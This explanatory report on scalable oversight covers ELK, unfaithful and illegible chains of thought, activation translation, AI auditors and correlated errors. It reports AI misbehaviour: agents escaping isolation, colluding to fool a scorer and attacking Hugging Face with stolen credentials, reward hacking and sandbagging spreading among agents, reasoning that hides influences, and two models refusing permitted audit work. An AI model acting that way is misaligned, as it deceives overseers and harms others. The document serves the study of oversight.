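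The *novelty* filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. A concept passed if activation patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left by the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The novelty filter compares patterns that AlphaZero's own network produces from two sets of games. It doesn't measure what grandmasters know, so an idea they understand but rarely get to use could also pass as new.

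### Teaching four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

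| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24. All four improved, though the fourth player by only one puzzle. Part of the gain may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, since no grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. But players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so they may have learned more than their scores reflect.

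One puzzle shows why an idea can look alien and then make sense. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where a pawn could chase it back to e3. The detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the shelter around Black's king, though it seems to waste time. In one later line, that weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

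That explanation needs no new vocabulary. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas but prioritizes them differently than people do. For instance, it gives less weight to how many pieces it has and more to space and activity. This is plausible because *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had earlier reported that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the self-taught network.

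The lesson did not work for another concept, playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed its move in a different position afterwards. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), presents the result as proof that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. The result is much weaker evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidate concepts. Some of these were surely junk, but others may have been useful ideas that a student network could not learn from a few dozen examples, or that a grandmaster could have learned even though the network did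 not. The method also misses any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

An overseer also needs to be able to reject bad plans. The grandmasters learned to find moves that AlphaZero recommended, and AlphaZero was not trying to mislead them. Nobody tested whether they would reject a bad plan built on the same concept.

### The diamond in the vault

A chess player can test an idea by playing it out. When overseers can't see how things turn out, they would like to ask the system what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines whether training can make its answers honest.

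In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. People judge the predicted videos, and the system learns to pick actions whose videos look good to them. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One sequence might stop a thief and another might let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, but both videos would show a diamond on its pedestal.

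To predict the second video, the system must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this its *latent knowledge*. The system is qualitatively better at planning than people are, but the fact people need is that the diamond is gone, and they can understand that without understanding how the theft works.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions. People train the reporter on easy cases and hope it will also answer hard questions honestly. In the easy cases, a weaker AI runs the vault, and people can be confident about what happened.

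Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training:

- A *direct translator* reports what the system knows, in human terms. If the system tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in the easy cases, where people are right. They differ only when a theft is too well disguised for people to notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. No label in the training data separates them, because people can't label the cases where they would be fooled.

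Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 easy cases and get 50 wrong. A perfect direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while a perfect human simulator reproduces all 10,000, so training favours the simulator.

Debate or AI-assisted review would let people label harder cases correctly, but a reporter could then learn to predict what a well-assisted person would believe, which is good enough only where the assistance leads people to the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of enriching the training data and, for each, describe a case in which it could still fail.

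They reject any proposal for which they can construct a plausible failure, even an unlikely one, so they do not show that training *would* produce a human simulator. A direct translator may turn out to be easier for a network to learn, since the system has already worked out what happened, but the labels alone can't guarantee that the network will learn it.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize competition for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes some entries that used pairs of cases with identical videos, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, so these proposals rewarded reporters whose answers differed. But a dishonest reporter could also earn the reward if its answers varied with some irrelevant hidden detail.

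### Chains of thought that are unreadable or incomplete

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. People or other models can read these steps for errors and signs of bad intentions. This works if the reader can follow the text and if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, but either condition can fail.

Arun Jose studied 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Training that rewards only correct answers often made the reasoning illegible, to AI readers as well as people, while the final answers stayed readable. Claude models were an exception. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions, where overseers most need to follow it. Accuracy fell by 53% when models could use only the legible parts of their reasoning, so the illegible parts apparently helped. However, when a model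 tried the same question repeatedly, its more legible attempts were no more or less accurate on average.

Illegible reasoning need not contain any deep idea. A person's private shorthand may be impossible for others to read even if it records only a shopping list. Conversely, a clearly written proof can depend on a concept its readers don't have. Only the second case involves a qualitative advantage, and better writing wouldn't remove it.

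A readable chain of thought can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39%.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives two examples from Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An analysis of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied mainly on its own result. In the other, a user asked for a random odd number,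 but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The problem may be growing. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective.

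In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that this risk can never disappear entirely. Language models compute with numbers and use words only for input and output, so translating between the two can always lose something. Mickens concludes that developers also need safeguards that work whether or not anyone can read a model's reasoning, such as isolating the model from sensitive systems.

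### Training for legibility

Developers can reward a model for being easy to check as well as for being right. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A "helpful" prover earned rewards when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, while a "sneaky" prover earned them when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. The verifier then learned from both provers' solutions, and the process repeated.

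During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check each solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. This is encouraging for oversight because small models are far cheaper than human raters. But people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work, so the same method also trains a model to write convincing mistakes.

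Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them.

Kirchner and colleagues' legible prover gained only about half as much accuracy from training as one trained purely to be correct, a loss they call a *legibility tax*. If ordinary training took a model from 40% to 60%, legibility training would take it to about 50%. The bank might gladly accept that loss in its payment software, since a change nobody can check isn't worth much to it, but a company competing to have the most capable model might not.

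One way to avoid the loss of accuracy is to train one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for readers. However, the rewritten argument may not be the one the first model actually used. This doesn't matter for a mathematical proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found, but it matters a great deal when overseers want to know why a system made a choice.

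These solutions were also easy enough that people could have checked them properly with more time, so the experiment shows that legibility training can narrow a speed gap. Clearer writing might also help people understand unfamiliar concepts, as a good textbook does, but an experiment on school mathematics can't test that.

### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can try to read a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train two copies of a model to do this. The first turns a set of activations into a short text, and the second receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the activations. The pair is rewarded more for closer reconstructions, so training pushes the first copy to put as much of the information as possible into the text.

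They measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the system does no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. After initial training on summarising text, the system scores about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

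The design avoids one difficulty of the diamond vault, because the reward doesn't depend on what any person believes about the activations. Earlier methods such as *LatentQA*, which train a model to answer questions about activations, need examples that pair activations with descriptions. But the reward doesn't depend on the text being true either, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code that looked like English and meant something else. The researchers found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

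The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing the translated text. In the odd-number example, the text mentioned the reward for even numbers. They changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The translation had apparently captured something that influenced the answer, even though the model had never written it down.

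Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the translations showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations. In a second experiment, an AI investigator tried to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

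The translations also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

Researchers can catch these errors by comparing the translation with the passage the model was reading. They have no such text for checking claims about what the model believes or intends, which is what an overseer most wants to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the translations to form hypotheses and then look for independent evidence. For instance, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and translations suggested it had decided the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then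 found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The system is also impractical to run on every step of a long transcript, because it writes hundreds of words or word pieces for every set of activations. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this kind of tool, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Can every concept be explained in small steps?

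The optimistic view is that people can learn any concept if someone breaks it into small enough steps and gives them enough time. Ngo's belief that almost any large project can be split into manageable subtasks fits this view. So does the example of the bishop move, which a grandmaster understood after seeing the line behind it.

Some recent work also supports this view. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding each neuron would still leave researchers far from understanding what billions of them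 do together.

Sceptics doubt that explanations can keep up with what networks learn. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between what training can teach a network and what people could learn through scientific inquiry with similar computing resources. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic has made a similar change. Neither change shows that complete explanations are impossible. Lindsey's reasons include the urgent need to investigate how current models misbehave.

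An explanation could be too long for anyone to understand, even if each step can be checked. Suppose explaining the idea behind the bank's third system takes ten million steps, and an engineer needs a minute to check each one. One engineer working 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years. A thousand engineers could finish in a month, but each would have seen only 10,000 steps, and none would understand the whole. If each of them misjudged just one step, the review would contain a thousand mistakes, and one mistake is enough for an obfuscated argument to pass.

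Checking the steps is enough for some purposes. A proof that passes a computer check is correct even if nobody understands the idea behind it. But the bank wants to predict what its software will do in cases the tests don't cover, so its engineers need to understand the idea behind it.

A shorter explanation risks leaving out what matters. A translation that captures 70% of the variation in a model's activations might still miss the fact an overseer needs, because a small part of the activations can decide the answer. Chess endings with seven or fewer pieces are an extreme example. Computers have solved all of them, and in some the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. A player can look up each move and confirm that it is best, but there may be no short explanation of the plan that would help in the next position.

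The chess experiment can't settle the argument because its filters kept the concepts that were easiest to teach and the players had limited time. Schut and colleagues think the grandmasters might have gained deeper insights with unlimited time. A harder test would give strong players months to study the concepts that the student network failed to learn. If they mastered most of the useful ones, much of AlphaZero's apparent qualitative advantage would be something people could overcome with enough time.

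## The Hugging Face incident: AI reviewers and 1,300 agent transcripts

In July 2026, three investigators had to review AI agents whose reasoning people could mostly follow but had no time to read. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them, mostly those with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages and began working together to fool the automatic scorer. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents also altered small parts of some records the investigators later used.

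METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators reconstructed this. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra (who had proposed sandwiching in 2021), worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, with access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

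### Three people and a thousand pages of analysis

Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. Raters in OpenAI's book summarisation experiment took about 12 hours to read each book. At that rate, one person would need 120,000 hours, or 60 working years, to read the transcripts once.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. An analysis agent often managed a tree of other agents, which searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to inspect. OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

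The analysis agents themselves wrote well over a thousand pages. At three minutes a page, reading a thousand pages would take 50 hours, about a third of the total working time of three people over six eight-hour days. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but the reports were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings, and a single message made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators often had to accept what the agents reported without verifying it.

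Some checks were easier because they had a definite answer. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also used a method for working out when each action happened, which they tested against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

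Mistakes still got through. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Estimates could also depend heavily on the wording of a question. The estimated share of agents that had shown interest in one kind of misconduct was 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones.

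Errors of interpretation were harder to catch. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the message board the attackers used to organise, so the approval came from other attackers.

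The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but they could not rule out deception elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of reviewer because about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of it. The rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

METR's investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, so by this report's test the agents had a quantity advantage. With AI-assisted review, three people reconstructed most of what had happened, which they could not otherwise have done in the time. But they were less confident in the result than they are about incidents simple enough to investigate by hand.

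### How much attention each action gets

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats this kind of shortage as the central case for scalable oversight. People could understand any one of an AI system's many actions if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do that for every action. They therefore need a *per-action oversight budget*, the amount of human work available for each action. This budget determines how subtle a bad action can be before reviewers miss it.

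Suppose the bank's agents take a million actions a day and 100 people review them for six hours each. The reviewers would have about two seconds per action. To spend ten minutes on every action, the bank would need almost 28,000 reviewers.

If an AI system picks out the most suspicious 1% of actions, the same 100 people can spend over three and a half minutes on each. If it picks out only 0.1%, they can spend 36 minutes on each, but nobody looks at the rest. An auditing test by Anthropic gives some support for having AI choose what people review. An automated auditing agent working alone exposed only one of three saboteur models. A person who read some of the transcripts it had scored as most concerning provided the evidence needed to catch the other two.

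The budget matters even for systems that are only slightly more capable than people. A company could probably recognise one dangerous action by such a system if it spent its whole budget on that action. But it has to divide the budget among all the system's actions, so the dangerous one might get only two seconds of attention.

Developers can also spend the budget differently. Today they usually train models on many cheap ratings. If more capable models learn more from each rating, it may be better to collect far fewer and spend hours on each. Training could then use judgements that are too expensive to make routinely.

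Even a review team with enough staff to check every action may finish too late to stop any of them. In the Hugging Face attack, agents went from their first successful breach to running code on the company's servers within a day. METR published its findings more than six weeks later. An investigation like that can help prevent future attacks, but stopping one in progress requires a monitor that responds within minutes or hours.

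### Fifty thousand false alarms

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well models do this kind of screening. It used transcripts of agents working on long tasks, which METR had collected and human reviewers had labelled. Some of the agents had engaged in *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to pass a task) and others in *sandbagging* (hiding what they could do). Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told models to sabotage a task and then removed the instruction from the models' reasoning.

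The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 had altered the scoring program to pass everything and said so in its chain of thought. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to audit the transcripts.

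A 5% false alarm rate is a serious problem when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor that catches 80% of them finds 80, but it also flags 5% of the other 999,900 transcripts, which is about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one in 630 flagged transcripts contains sandbagging. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged transcript, the bank's 100 reviewers will need 14 working days to check them all.

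With a higher threshold, the auditors would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't good enough where people need to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

Even that second use works poorly when bad transcripts are rare. If 10% of transcripts were bad, the auditor would flag 12.5% of them, and if 20% were bad, it would flag 20%, which is an easy difference to see. But if 100 in a million were bad, it would flag about 50,075, compared with 50,000 if none were. If its false-alarm rate were actually 5.1% instead of 5%, it would raise about 1,000 more false alarms, enough to hide the 80 correct flags.

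False alarms of this kind mattered much less in the Hugging Face investigation. More than half of the agents on the message board had joined the attack, so the investigators could easily find examples. But they struggled to understand what the agents had done and why. A detection rate doesn't measure how well an auditor explains a transcript.

### Would more AI reviewers help?

If one AI reviewer is unreliable, an obvious solution is to add a second. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two reviewers are wrong about the same item as

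*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains.

A correlation of 0.56 is realistic for strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, when the models picked the better of two answers. The table applies the formula to the million transcripts, assuming that two auditors with the same error rates are just as correlated when reviewing transcripts.

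| Rule for flagging a transcript | Correlation of errors | Bad transcripts caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor flags it | – | 80 | 50,000 |
| Either of two flags it | 0 | 96 | 97,500 |
| Either of two flags it | 0.56 | 87 | 70,900 |
| Both flag it | 0 | 64 | 2,500 |
| Both flag it | 0.56 | 73 | 29,100 |

Requiring both auditors to agree would remove 95% of the false alarms if their errors were independent, but only about 42% if the errors were correlated. Sending a transcript to people when either auditor flags it would catch 16 more bad transcripts with independent errors and seven more with correlated errors.

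Adding many more auditors runs into the same limit. Hossain and colleagues express the value of *n* equally correlated judges as an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Hossain and colleagues made ten weaker judges by giving each of five models two styles of instruction. With an average correlation of 0.21, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three stronger models were right 91–93% of the time, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4, because they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. At a correlation of 0.56, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 1.8. The formula behind these figures measures how precise the judges' average verdict is, not how often a majority is right, so two reviewers could not necessarily replace the thousand.

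A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, which gave some wrong answers enough votes to win.

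### Why models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are independent. If each is right on 90% of questions, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match 82% of the time by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by its maximum possible value. If the two models' results matched 91% of the time, a simple version of the measure would give (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. The full version also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they gave the same wrong answer.

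Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

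They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. This is a problem for AI review, because people will rely on it most when models are too capable for them to check directly. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and it doesn't show what causes the similarity. Hossain and colleagues' newer results suggest the same pattern.

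It is less clear whether overseers should choose a reviewer from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between strong models from one provider and strong models from several. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate also mattered, and a reviewer that is more different can be less accurate.

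Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising, though the results are uneven. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones. On one set of questions, this made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models. On a second set, the mixed group was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

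METR's investigators got their second opinion on the malicious code change from another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol. A different model might also have treated the message board's approval as an excuse, but a copy of the first reviewer was an especially weak check. AI critics of code face the same problem when they review the work of a closely related model.

Overseers can detect some errors that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a pair of claims of which exactly one can be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The test misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It would also rarely catch a reviewer that always sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, because such a reviewer would rarely contradict itself.

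Another option is to make each answer easier for people to check. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model to turn a question about another model into a short program that a person can run. To test for sandbagging, for example, the program could give a model the same tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety test, and compare the results. This would help with questions about how a model tends to behave, but it is less suited to reconstructing why 700 agents joined one attack, because nobody can rerun that week with a single detail changed.

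### When cheating spreads

Under the two-second budget, each action counts as a separate risk, but one agent's misconduct can influence others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this influence, with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The rules prohibited code written specially to pass that test and required agents to report a problem they couldn't solve.

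When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Most experiments used one small OpenAI model, but four other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

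In one experiment, an AI reviewer judged the code before other agents saw it. It approved only one of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measures of detection. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. They could still see a method that passed the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop this.

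Warnings worked much better before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it had. A later note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A correct verdict that arrives late is therefore much less effective than an early one, even if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime.

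Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Three rounds after the first wave of copying, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings.

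Cheating becomes easier to find by random sampling as it spreads, but by then it has done more damage. A reviewer who checks ten of the 256 agents at random has a 4% chance of including the planted cheater. Once 30% of agents are cheating, the same check has a 97% chance of finding at least one cheater.

These networks may exaggerate the danger in ordinary work. The experimenters supplied the first cheat, and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. But cheating also spread without a planted cheater in a group of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and the system then saved that agent's fraudulent proofs in a library that the other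 agents used to learn good technique. The cheat spread within 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported it, but according to Vaid they could not stop it.

### Is a large group as hard to oversee as one smarter mind?

AI researchers disagree about whether it matters for oversight that an AI's advantage comes from numbers. On one view, a group of AI systems that is collectively far more capable than any group of people is hard to oversee for the same reasons as a single brilliant system. Copies can share everything they know with very little loss, which human teams can't do, so the group may work much more like one mind than a human team would.

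The opposing view is that a group gives overseers more control. They can keep the copies apart and still get useful work from them, test each copy before letting it meet the others, decide how the group starts out, and limit its memory and computing power. None of this is possible with a single mind that already surpasses them. Supporters accept that a large group left to interact freely for long enough would be about as hard to control as one superintelligent system.

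The July incident is evidence for both views. Working together, the agents reached some goals that METR thinks similar agents could not have reached alone, however long they ran. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A reviewer who judged each agent separately would miss why they did this, because an agent that hurts its own chances just looks incompetent until the reviewer reads what it told the others.

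But the group also had weaknesses that a single mind would not. Its members duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, and in the period METR examined they never found a general way to fool the scorer. They also had to put their plans into messages, which investigators could later read. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Reviewers with little time could learn a great deal by starting with such an agent.

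Isolating agents helps only while the isolation holds. OpenAI meant to isolate these agents, but they communicated through a software store they all shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 of them had exchanged over a thousand messages. GPT-5.6 Sol and three investigators spent days judging those messages, but an overseer doesn't have to understand messages between supposedly isolated agents to know that the agents shouldn't be sending them.

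## AI mathematics in 2026: proofs checked by machine

Mathematicians can check a proof with an ordinary computer program, which doesn't share an AI reviewer's blind spots. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

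Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

The model had a quantity advantage, since no mathematics department could read 722 research papers in a week. Some of its constructions looked alien to specialists, so it may have had a qualitative advantage too.

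### How Lean checks a proof

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls Lean the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. He uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have already proved in it. Here is a short theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b k m : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
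  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. If *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, so that both are even, then *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is also even. The last line is the proof. It replaces *a* with 2*k* and *b* with 2*m*, then uses the rule that 2(*k* + *m*) equals 2*k* + 2*m*. Both sides of the equation are then identical, which completes the proof.

Nobody has to trust the command that does the rewriting, because it produces a detailed record of inferences, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each one follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the theorem ended in 2(*k* + *m*) + 1, the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

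The kernel applies the same rules to familiar and bizarre arguments, and checking a longer proof takes more computing but no more insight. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of the Lean code as 17.4 million lines. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take 24 working years.

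Checking a proof by machine can still require an inconvenient amount of computing power. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

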